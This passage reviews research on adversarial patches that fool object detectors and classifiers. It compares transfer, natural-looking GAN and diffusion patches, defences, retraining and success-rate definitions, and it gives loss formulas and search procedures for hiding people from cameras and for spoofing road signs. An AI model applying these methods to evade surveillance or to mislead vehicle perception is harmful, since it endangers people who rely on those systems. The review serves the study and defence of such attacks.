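Two of the earliest studies disagree sharply on whether patches transfer between detectors. Liu and colleagues reported almost complete transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions, with an mAP below 2 on the unseen detector. Thys and colleagues found that their person patch, made on YOLOv2, did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

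The person patch transfers to some extent. In T-SEA's tests, Thys's method left Faster R-CNN with 39.3% of its clean score, 22 points lower than a plain grey patch did. The AdvSerial comparison also found a much larger effect than that of grey. It is harder to explain why DPatch did so much better.

DPatch most likely transferred because its pixels were unclipped. It had little effect left to transfer once Lee and Kolter clipped it and varied its position, though they didn't test the clipped version on a second detector. Unclipped pixels can't be the whole explanation, because the DPatches made with COCO images were presumably unclipped too, and they were much less effective.

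Patch placement probably doesn't explain the gap in transfer. DPatch was placed in a corner of the image and had to affect objects elsewhere, while Thys and colleagues put their patch on the person, which should have made their task easier. A fixed corner does help a patch on the detector it was trained on, but much of that advantage would disappear on a detector with a different input size or grid. None of these studies compared transfer from different positions.

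The choice of metric could matter more, since false boxes lower mAP, while Thys and colleagues were concerned only with whether the detector found people. Still, false boxes are unlikely to explain most of the drop, because the DPatch made on YOLO targeted only the "person" class but left Faster R-CNN with an average precision below 5 in all 20 classes. Recall would settle the question, though Liu and colleagues don't report it.

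## Can a patch look natural and still work?

A patch can look like an ordinary picture and still fool a model, but it is usually less effective. Most patches that hide people are garish patterns, so a guard may notice one on a shirt even when the detector misses the person wearing it.

An attacker can constrain a patch's appearance by keeping it close to a chosen picture, as Brown and colleagues did when they disguised a patch as tie-dye. An attacker can also search only among pictures that a generative model can produce, so most candidates already look like something familiar, such as a dog or a flower. The smoothness term in Thys's method does neither, and a smooth patch can still look very odd.

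### Staying close to a chosen picture

In *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called PS-GAN to turn doodles into adversarial patches. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two parts that train against each other. A generator makes pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. PS-GAN's generator G takes a starting picture δ and returns an altered version, G(δ). Training it lowers

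L_GAN + λ · ‖G(δ) − δ‖ + γ · log P(true class)

The first term is low when the discriminator classifies the patched photograph as untouched. The second measures how far the patch has moved from the starting picture, and the last falls as the classifier's confidence in the correct class drops. A larger λ keeps the doodle closer to the starting picture but weakens the attack. The method places the patch where a Grad-CAM heatmap of the photograph is strongest.

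The researchers chose doodles for traffic signs because people scrawl on signs. For ordinary photographs from ImageNet, they started from pictures of apples, oranges and baseballs. The patches covered 1.6% of the image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy.

| Patch | Traffic signs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Starting picture, unaltered | 85.6% | 67.6% |
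| PS-GAN, strong limit on changes | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| LaVAN | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| PS-GAN, weak limit on changes | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Keeping the patch close to the original doodle weakened the attack, but it still worked on most signs. The unaltered doodles lowered the classifier's accuracy by only four points, so the optimised changes caused nearly all of the attack's effect. On ImageNet, however, the unaltered pictures lowered accuracy by 20 points.

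PS-GAN's lead over the older methods when the limit was weak means little. All the accuracies under attack are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from 64 images, and the gap between 1.5% and 3.1% would then be a single image. Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate how the patches looked. In their physical test, four printed patches stuck on a real speed-limit sign reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 17.2%.

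### Searching among a generator's pictures

A trained generator turns a short list of random numbers, called the latent vector z, into a picture G(z). In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) left the generator's weights fixed and optimised z to hide people. They look for

ẑ = arg min_z E[ maxⱼ (objⱼ · personⱼ) ] + 0.1 · TV(G(z)), with every |zᵢ| ≤ τ

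Here objⱼ and personⱼ are the detector's objectness and "person" probability for box j when the people in the image wear the patch G(z). TV is the smoothness term, and the average runs over the training images. At each step, the computer follows the gradient back through the detector to the patch, and then through the generator to z:

z ← clip( z − η · ∇L, −τ, τ )

L is the whole loss and η is the step size. (The published formula has a plus sign, which would raise the loss.)

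The limit τ on the generator's input z controls how realistic the patch looks. The generator was trained on random vectors whose entries nearly all lay between −3 and 3, and it may produce unrealistic pictures when z is far outside that range. Hu and colleagues' usual setting of τ = 50 is therefore quite loose.

This search can't find a stronger patch than the best unrestricted one, because every picture the generator makes is also a possible pattern of pixels:

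min_z L(G(z)) ≥ minₚ L(p)

Hu and colleagues mostly used BigGAN, a generator that turns 120 numbers into a picture with 49,152 colour values. An ordinary attack can adjust each colour value separately, but changing one of the 120 numbers alters much of the picture at once. They add that training has already made detectors insensitive to most variation in natural images, so a natural-looking patch has fewer weaknesses to exploit.

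The table gives average precision for detecting people on INRIA, with each detector's score on clean images set to 100. Hu and colleagues made a separate dog patch for each detector.

| Detector | Plain grey | Dog patch made on this detector | Thys's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
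| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 42.5 | 39.4 |

The dog patches had a much larger effect than merely covering people would, but the patch by Thys and colleagues was stronger on all six detectors, even though they had made it using only one of them.

The dog patches' results also varied with the starting point of the search. For YOLOv4-tiny, precision averaged 15.0 over three starting points, according to the *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021), compared with 8.7 in the table. The choice of generator mattered even more. Patches from an anime-face generator left precision between 34 and 40.

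A small search space also makes it harder to find a patch that still works when conditions change. When Hu and colleagues trained and tested a patch with simulated rotation, shifts, creases, blur and occlusion all at once, precision was 60.4. They suggest that the generator may be unable to produce any picture that withstands all of these changes.

In a physical test, a person wore a T-shirt printed with a patch and was filmed from about 2 metres away. YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer in 24% of cases in a laboratory and 43% on grass, compared with 100% for a person in an ordinary shirt. In a further outdoor test, recall was 51% when the wearer faced the camera and 82% when the wearer turned. The tests did not include a shirt with an unoptimised picture of a dog, so part of the effect may come from having any large picture on the chest.

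### When a generator makes the search easier

The inequality compares the best patches that exist, but an attacker can use only the patches they find. A smaller search space can help when the search is difficult, as it is for a black-box attacker without gradients.

In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), from Ben-Gurion University and the company DeepKeep, searched BigGAN's latent space using only the detector's output scores. Their evolution strategy repeats four steps:

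1. Draw n random vectors, ε₁ to εₙ.
2. Generate a patch from each z + σεᵢ, paste it into training images and record the average loss Lᵢ.
3. Estimate the gradient as (1/nσ) · Σ Lᵢεᵢ.
4. Move z a small step against this estimate, and clip its entries to between −10 and 10.

The estimate works because, for a small σ, each loss is roughly L(z) + σ(εᵢ · ∇L). The random vectors average to zero, so the L(z) term cancels over many draws and the rest averages to the gradient. The estimate is noisier when there are more numbers to adjust, so it helps to search over 120 numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

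The loss also includes a term from an ordinary classifier to keep the patch recognisable as a member of its class, because patches otherwise tended to become abstract. The table gives average precision for people. The pixel search, NES, is a similar evolution strategy that adjusts the patch's pixels directly.

| Detector | No patch | Black-box, pixels (NES) | Black-box, generator | White-box, generator (Hu) | White-box, pixels (Thys) |
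|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 77.7 | 23.2 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 77.9 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 11.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 71.8 | 28.6 | 36.1 | 25.6 |
| SSD | 72.4 | 67.2 | 37.2 | 35.9 | 43.7 |
| DETR | 95.4 | 87.7 | 57.3 | 86.6 | 85.9 |

The black-box search was far more effective with a generator than when it searched over pixels. With the generator, it beat only one of the two white-box attacks on YOLOv5s and only one on SSD, although Lapid and colleagues say it beat both on each detector. It beat both on DETR, but they ran the white-box attacks with default settings, which may not suit that detector. Each figure for their own attack is the best result from eight settings.

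The attack tried about 110,000 candidate patches and needed the detector's confidence scores, which an attacker facing a surveillance camera would rarely have. All the tests were digital.

A generator also helped in a white-box attack. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 classifier with universal, targeted patches covering one sixteenth of the image. They made the patches by adjusting the internal values of BigGAN, an image generator, and added penalties so that each patch would look realistic and resemble something other than its target. They compared seven versions of the attack, with 250 patches for each, and the version without a generator or these penalties, which follows Brown and colleagues, was the least effective.

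This may be due to how they selected the patches. They kept a patch only if the classifier, given the patch alone, did not assign it to the target class. Unrestricted patches often resemble their targets, so this rule may have excluded some of the strongest ones.

Casper and colleagues also printed the ten best of another 100 generated patches and photographed them beside nine objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 31%, more than half the figure from the digital test. They judged realism by another classifier's confidence in the class that the patch resembled and by their own impressions.

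They were mainly interested in what the patches reveal about the classifier. An unrestricted patch that made it mistake bees for flies had no recognisable objects, but a generated one contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". They tried up to ten pasted pictures for most such attacks and published the six strongest results out of 50 images. The examples show that the classifier makes this association, but not how often it would cause a mistake.

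### What people thought of the patches

Hu and colleagues asked 24 people to vote for the patches that looked natural. In the published examples, two of their own patches got votes from 67% and 75% of participants, compared with 8% for one of Thys's patches and 50% for one of Wu's. In a separate survey of 24 people, everyone voted for a real photograph and 62.5% voted for a generated patch. Ten people also ranked five patches, made with different limits on z, by how natural they looked, and the less natural patches were generally stronger.

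Lapid and colleagues had 40 people rate the naturalness of nine patches from 1 to 7, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. Their own patches averaged 72, Hu's averaged 60, and the unrestricted patches averaged about 14. But the scores for Hu's three patches ranged from 25 to 100, so three patches per method are too few to show which generator-based method produces more natural-looking patches.

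In both surveys, people judged the patches as pictures. Neither survey tested whether a guard would notice a patch on a shirt or a driver would notice one on a road sign, which is what an attacker needs to know.

### Patches from diffusion models

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model to make natural-looking patches meant to fool object detectors. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt.

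*AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion with the prompt "a dog, 8k". It optimises the starting noise and the numbers that represent an empty prompt in the first denoising step. Stable Diffusion produces good pictures only if the noise still resembles the random noise it was trained on. *AdvLogo* therefore converts the noise into frequencies with a Fourier transform, makes limited changes there and converts it back. Each frequency depends on every point of the noise, so changing one alters the whole pattern slightly instead of distorting one spot.

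Computing the gradient through all 20 denoising steps would take a lot of memory, so Miao and colleagues treat the noise that the model predicts in the later steps as constant.

They made patches using each of seven detectors and tested every patch on all seven. The table gives averages calculated from their results, with clean images scoring 100. SAC is a defence that finds patches and removes them from the image.

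| Method | On the detector used to make the patch | On the six others | On the six others, with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys | 13.0 | 46.8 | 55.3 |
| Hu | 57.4 | 59.9 | not reported |
| AdvLogo | 34.5 | 47.9 | 48.3 |

AdvLogo was much weaker than Thys's method on the detector used to make the patch, but almost as strong on the others. Restricting the search may keep the patch from overfitting to one detector, much as T-SEA does by varying the surrogate. Optimising a dog picture on YOLOv2 reduced the average score of the six other detectors to 44.1, compared with 73.9 for the same picture unoptimised.

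Miao and colleagues judged the patches' appearance with a model that predicts how attractive a picture is, rather than by asking people. AdvLogo's patches scored higher than those from Hu's method, but an attractive patch may still be conspicuous.

Hu's method did much worse here than in the original study. On YOLOv4, for example, precision was 72.5 instead of 22.6. However, Lapid and colleagues got results close to the original on small YOLO detectors. Patch size could explain part of this conflict. When Hu and colleagues reduced the size setting from 0.25 to 0.15 in their own test on YOLOv4-tiny, precision rose from 5.9 to 36.8.

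Later research has used diffusion models for other tasks, such as creating false traffic signs with DiffSign. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several attacks on YOLO, Faster R-CNN and DETR, including BadPatch, which lets the attacker choose the patch's style. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes patches against face recognition systems.

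*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a patch, made with a diffusion model, that attacks models that control robots. The paper's measures of naturalness include the colour difference across the patch's edge and the amount of fine variation inside the patch. A plain square in the colour of the background would score very well on both, so these two measure how well a patch blends in more than whether it looks like a real object.

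### Natural-looking patches that affect nearby objects

In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) tried to hide nearby objects from YOLOv3 with flower patches. They placed each patch at a fixed position in COCO images and optimised it to suppress every detection.

Generators did not always produce natural-looking patches. BigGAN's daisy patch turned completely black during training on a single image until the researchers randomly varied its brightness and contrast. They also tried DCGAN, a simpler generator trained on flower photographs, and a method that trains the generator and the patch together. The table gives the results for universal patches.

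| Patch | Average precision for people | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 43.8 |
| Plain black | 55.2 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted | 28.4 | 3.4 |
| BigGAN, first patch | 39.3 | 4.4 |
| BigGAN, second patch | 32.0 | 4.1 |
| DCGAN | 41.2 | 3.8 |
| Generator and patch trained together | 46.0 | 3.9 |

A plain black square lowered mAP almost as much as any optimised patch, so the precision for detecting people is more informative. By that measure, all the flower patches had a real effect, but the unrestricted patch was the strongest.

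Pavlitskaya and colleagues report an evident trade-off between how natural a patch looks and how well it works, partly because BigGAN's patches looked the most natural and left the detector with the highest mAP. The results for detecting people don't follow that pattern. Both BigGAN patches hid people better than the DCGAN patch, whose daisy was no longer recognisable, but BigGAN's patches were also four times as large during training. The test set had only 45 images, and the two BigGAN patches differed by seven points, more than the gap between the better one and the unrestricted patch. The study didn't ask people to rate how natural the patches looked.

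### Do natural looks defeat automatic detection?

Zheng and colleagues used their 2025 benchmark of 94 patch types and 94,000 images to test whether a patch can look natural and still work. The table gives average precision for detecting people under four attacks, with and without defences.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys (unrestricted) | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
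| T-SEA (unrestricted) | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| Hu (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| Lin (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

The defences recovered much less precision under the natural-looking patches, but those patches had done much less damage to begin with. An attacker would usually do better with Thys's patch, even against a defence. Of the six defences compared, only NAPGuard left precision lower under a natural-looking patch than under Thys's, by 0.4 points.

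A separate measure, the overlap between the area a defence marked and the patch, shows how well the defence located the patch. SAC and NAPGuard learn to recognise patches from examples. SAC's overlap was 20.9% for Thys's patches, 0.1% for Hu's and 1.3% for Lin's. NAPGuard's was 65.2% for Thys's, 10.6% for Hu's and 35.0% for Lin's. PAD, which looks for regions that don't fit the rest of the picture, located natural-looking patches about as well as Thys's.

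A natural appearance can hide a patch from some patch-detection methods, which helps the attacker most when the patch is also strong. In a test by Miao and colleagues, AdvLogo and Thys's method were about equally effective against unseen detectors that had no defence. Adding the SAC defence raised the detectors' precision by 8.5 points under Thys's method but only 0.4 points under AdvLogo.

Earlier researchers attributed the difficulty of detecting natural-looking patches to high frequencies, meaning fine detail that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. They thought unrestricted patches had unusual fine detail that made them easier to detect, while natural-looking patches resembled their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues compared the frequencies in both kinds of patch and found little difference.

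Zheng and colleagues then compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much sets of images differ in the features that a classifier extracts from them. The unrestricted patches were similar to one another, while the natural-looking ones differed more from them. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the data distribution. A defence trained on one kind of patch may not recognise another.

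Retraining supports this explanation. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, NAPGuard and a third defence, Adyolo, on their more varied collection, precision under the natural-looking patches rose by about 8 points on average. Their reported overall gain of 15 points also includes unrestricted patches, and a large part of it comes from the rise in SAC's precision from 4.2 to 71.3 under Wu's patch, which was not in the training data.

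The comparison makes high frequencies unlikely to be the main cause, but the evidence doesn't show which features the defences had been missing. More varied examples would probably help whatever those features were, and frequencies are part of a data distribution.

An attacker also doesn't need a natural-looking picture to evade a defence. Zheng and colleagues optimised patches to overcome each defence, and these patches easily bypassed SAC, though PAD remained fairly robust.

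## Are newer detectors harder to fool, and can published numbers show it?

Most of the well-known patch results come from tests on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and early versions of Faster R-CNN, all released by 2018. Patches made for these detectors often fail on newer ones, but an attacker who can optimise a new patch on a recent detector can still hide most people from it. Published success rates don't reliably show how much detectors' resistance to patches has changed, because researchers count successes differently.

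### One attack on several generations

A fair comparison applies the same attack to old and new detectors and makes a separate patch for each. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *PBCAT*, using Thys's method on three designs. With the patches, average precision for detecting people was 37.3 on Faster R-CNN (2015), 53.9 on FCOS (2019) and 2.4 on DN-DETR (2022), so the newest design was by far the easiest to fool.

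Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested the most recent detectors in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They made one universal patch for each of eleven models and pasted it onto people, making it half as wide as the shorter side of the person's box. Five of the models are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and return the coordinates of a box.

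Liang and colleagues first cover part of the person with a plain grey square and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person. Their success rate is the share of these images in which the optimised patch makes the model fail. For ten of the models, the table gives the success rate on photographs like those used in training, how much of that rate comes from images in which the model returned no box at all, and the success rate on street scenes filmed from a car.

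| Model | Success rate | No box returned | Success rate, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s | 65.3% | 62.2% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 53.5% | 80.4% |
| Grounding DINO (Tiny) | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 (vision-language) | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% |
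| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL (vision-language) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (vision-language) | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% |

In purely digital tests, YOLO26, from 2026, resisted its patch better than YOLO11 resisted its own, especially in street scenes. There was only one patch per model, so the gap could partly be due to luck in the optimisation.

The rates for the last three models may be low because the attack was poorly suited to them. InternVL3 and PaliGemma 2 start each box with a special marker, and a patch that makes this marker unlikely removes the box. The last three write coordinates as ordinary text, so the patch has to move the box, which it was not trained to do. Rewording the request also raised MiniCPM-V's failure rate from 9.2% to 42.7% with the same patch.

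### Old patches on new detectors

Some of Liang and colleagues' photographs already showed people in shirts printed with patches made for older detectors. All six of the newer detectors they tested found every one of these people. But YOLO11s and YOLO26s could still be fooled. When the researchers added patches made for those two detectors, both missed everyone they had found with the grey square. The test set had only 41 photographs of people in these shirts.

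A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that newer detectors are more robust. Patches can also fail to transfer to older detectors. Hoory and colleagues found that patches made on YOLOv2 succeeded in 10.5% to 13.8% of frames on YOLOv3 and did not transfer to Fast R-CNN, which is older than YOLOv2.

*DePatch* (2024) suggests that the R-CNN family is harder to evade because its architecture produces more candidate boxes, each of which is another chance to find the object. Faster R-CNN does start with more candidates than YOLO, but it passes only a few hundred to its second stage, so the count depends on the stage.

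The largest transfer test is by Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*. They made ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tried all 280 on every detector. The larger versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, the newest YOLO models in the test, best resisted patches made on other families. The small versions did not share this advantage, so size mattered as well as age. Patches made on larger networks tended to transfer better.

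The same test shows how a weak attack can make a detector look robust. Patches made on YOLO-NAS damaged its performance less than patches made on almost any other family did. An attacker with full access to a detector should do at least as well as one without it, so the optimisation on YOLO-NAS probably failed to find the strongest patches.

### Attacking and retraining YOLOv10

A detector's training can matter more than its age. In their 2026 study of higher-order patches, Bayer and colleagues alternated between attacking YOLOv10 and retraining it:

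1. Optimise a patch against the ordinary detector. This is a first-order patch.
2. Retrain the detector on photographs in which a quarter of the people carry the patch. This gives a first-order detector.
3. Optimise a second-order patch against the retrained detector.
4. Repeat, up to a fifth-order detector and sixth-order patches.

They ran four versions of this cycle, making either one or three new patches in each round and retraining on either the newest patches alone or all the patches so far. They then tested each detector on four fresh patches of each order. As a control, they measured how much plain squares in eleven shades of grey lowered average precision, and subtracted that from the drop the patches caused.

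In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no older ones, the grey squares left precision at 0.52, and the patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average. All the retrained detectors resisted first-order patches better than the original did. But higher-order patches did more damage on average, so each round of retraining left weaknesses that a new patch could exploit.

Training on three new patches per round helped, but the detectors partly lost their resistance to older patches. A second-order detector, for instance, did worse against first-order patches than the first-order detector had. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set fixed this, but precision was still lower with new patches than with grey squares. Bayer and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is not enough by itself.

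One reason may be a mismatch in patch size. The patches' width was 75% to 90% of the shorter side of the person's box in the retraining, but 50% in the main test.

The researchers also tried the patches on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. When the cycle kept all the earlier patches, later patches were generally more effective against these detectors, though the effect rose and fell between rounds. When it used only the newest patches, the second-order patches beat the first-order ones, but later orders tended to be weaker. The published results average over all 21 detectors, so they don't show whether YOLOv12 is harder to fool than YOLOv9.

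### How much difference can training make?

Li and colleagues had more success retraining their three detectors. They recomputed the patches throughout training and added faint adversarial noise to the whole image. They also started from a network that already resisted such noise. The table gives the average precision for people at an IoU of 0.5, with Thys's patch re-optimised for each retrained detector.

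| Detector | Ordinary training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 77.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 56.3 |

Two detectors of the same design can differ by 40 or 50 points because of their training. The retrained Faster R-CNN was still vulnerable, since a patch lowered its precision from 95.4.

The faint noise was essential. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on square patches alone, it scored 35.4, no better than with ordinary training. Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8. Bayer and colleagues also got disappointing results with patches alone. Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO model because they had no suitable noise-resistant network to start from.

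Retraining also made patches transfer less well. With T-SEA's patch, which was made on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, precision was 31.7 on that detector and 90.9 on the retrained one. An attacker who uses a public model as a surrogate may therefore overestimate how well a patch will work on a hardened version of that model.

### A side-by-side test of published attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran several published attacks under the same conditions for the 2025 version of their survey. DPatch lowered mAP by only 6.4% on Faster R-CNN and 4.0% on YOLOv3, although the original study had reported near-total failure of both detectors it attacked. Nguyen and colleagues allowed ten optimisation steps per image, whereas the original study used up to 200,000, so the small drops mainly show that DPatch is slow to optimise. DPAttack, another patch method, lowered mAP by 20.0% on Faster R-CNN. The survey lists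 a 22.7% drop for DPAttack on YOLOv3, but the mAP values it reports, 52.8 before the attack and 45.0 after, give a drop of 14.8%.

The survey also concludes that newer detectors resist transferred attacks better, but this evidence comes from faint noise over the whole image, which is a poor guide to patches. Noise made on four older detectors lowered mAP by 23.3% on a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone, but by only 6.1% on the larger version of Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO may be more robust, or it may have less in common with the four detectors used to make the noise. It also lost less mAP to random noise (2.5%, compared with 5.3% for the Faster R-CNN).

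DETR appeared to be the most robust detector in the white-box test, where it lost 8.0% of its mAP, but noise made on RetinaNet reduced its mAP by 8.8%. Since full access to DETR gave the attack no advantage, the white-box test probably missed the detector's real weaknesses, as with YOLO-NAS.

### Three success rates from one set of detections

Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their comparison because each paper defines success differently. An invented example shows how much the definition can matter. The table gives a detector's scores for eight people in a set of photographs, each scored without a patch, with a plain grey patch and with an optimised one.

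| Person | No patch | Grey patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| G | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| H | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Three reasonable rules give three different success rates for the optimised patch:

| People counted | Detection threshold | Missed with the patch | Success rate |
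|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone a human labelled | 0.50 | B to H, 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Everyone a human labelled | 0.25 | E to H, 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Only those found with the grey patch | 0.25 | E and F, 2 of 6 | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 turns B, C and D from successes into failures. Lee and Kolter's results also depended heavily on the threshold. Three of the eight people here would count as successes under the 2026 test that requires a final score of at most 0.10 and a drop of at least 0.25.

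The success rate also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the detector's own detections on the clean photographs are treated as correct, as in Thys's test, H is excluded because the detector never found that person. The success rate at the lower threshold is then three of seven, or 43%.

The third rule is Liang and colleagues' method. The older alternative, which Thys's random-noise control makes possible, is to subtract the share of people the control hides from the share the optimised patch hides. Here the grey patch hides two of the eight people and the optimised patch hides four, a difference of 25 percentage points. Liang and colleagues argue that subtraction can understate the attack when the control hides many people, because it leaves out people whom both patches hide.

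A grey patch isn't a perfectly neutral control either. Bayer and colleagues found that all the detectors in their 2024 study were especially sensitive to mid-grey. They suspect this is because training often uses that shade to fill empty parts of an image. A study that uses only mid-grey may therefore overstate how much of the effect comes from covering the person.

The required overlap between boxes can change the result even more than the threshold. When Liang and colleagues raised the IoU needed for a correct detection from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate against Qwen3-VL rose from 20.1% to 95.6%. The model still returned a box every time, but few boxes were accurate enough to count as correct. For PaliGemma 2, which usually returned no box when it failed, the rate rose only from 55.2% to 68.6%.

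Patch size differs even between studies by the same team. Bayer and colleagues made their test patches 75% as wide as the shorter side of the person's box in 2024, and 50% as wide in their main 2026 test. On a 100 × 240 pixel box, the first patch covers 23% of the area and the second covers 10%.

Rates per video frame are also hard to compare with rates per photograph, because neighbouring frames look so alike.

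Some papers still put such figures side by side. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* has a table that lists earlier methods with their published results and its own method under a new protocol. The entry for Lapid's universal patch is 23.2%, the average precision that remained after the attack. A stronger attack lowers this number but raises an attack success rate, so readers can't rank the two kinds of figures against each other.

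### Realistic patches on real road signs

Most digital tests paste a patch into an image without matching the light in the scene. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a more realistic test from 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs. For each sign, they used four reference points to work out its perspective, so that the patch tilts and shrinks with the sign. They then adjusted every patch pixel P to the light:

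P′ = αP + β

Here β is a low percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the gap between that and a high percentile. If a shaded sign's values run from 0.2 to 0.5, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, so a patch that ranges from black (0) to white (1) keeps less than a third of its contrast.

To check the simulation, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch, and compared the printed patches with simulated ones. The check covered the patches' corners and colours, but not whether a detector makes the same mistakes on printed and simulated patches. Nguyen and colleagues overlook this check when they write that nobody had tested the simulation's fidelity.

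The main comparison groups the signs into 11 types by shape and size and uses one patch for each pairing of sign type and detector. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the unpatched sign but misses or misclassifies the patched one. The simple simulation puts a drawing of a sign on a random background and rotates it slightly. The table gives the success rate in the simple simulation, then the rate in the realistic test. DINO is a transformer detector from 2022, unrelated to the classifier of the same name.

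| Patch | Share of a stop sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 9% | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 19% | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 37% | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The simple simulation overstated the attack in every case, by up to 50 points for the smallest patch. It also poorly predicted which signs were vulnerable. Against Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch succeeded on about 99% of both circular signs and small diamonds in the simulation, but on 26% of the circles and 89% of the small diamonds in the realistic test. The diamond figure may be inflated because small and large diamonds are separate classes, so mistaking one size for the other counts as a successful attack.

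Lighting explains much of the gap. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, mAP under attack fell by a further 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 17 on YOLOF. Replacing the full perspective transform with simple shifting and resizing lowered it by only 3 and 1 points, respectively. A patch optimised at full contrast is therefore likely to be less effective on a real street than the attacker expects.

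Retraining on patched signs cut the smallest patch's realistic success rate from 39.2% to 5.1% on Faster R-CNN and from 28.0% to 0.1% on DINO. The DINO figure is suspicious because the retrained detector missed 6.1% of signs without a patch and only 1.1% with one. The detector may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to some of the patches.

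They conclude that patches are less of a threat than earlier work suggested, and that clearly visible ones fool an ordinary detector on less than 28% of signs. That figure matches only the result for the smallest patch on DINO. The two larger stickers together fooled all three ordinary detectors on more than 80% of signs, and at that size DINO no longer had an advantage over the older Faster R-CNN.
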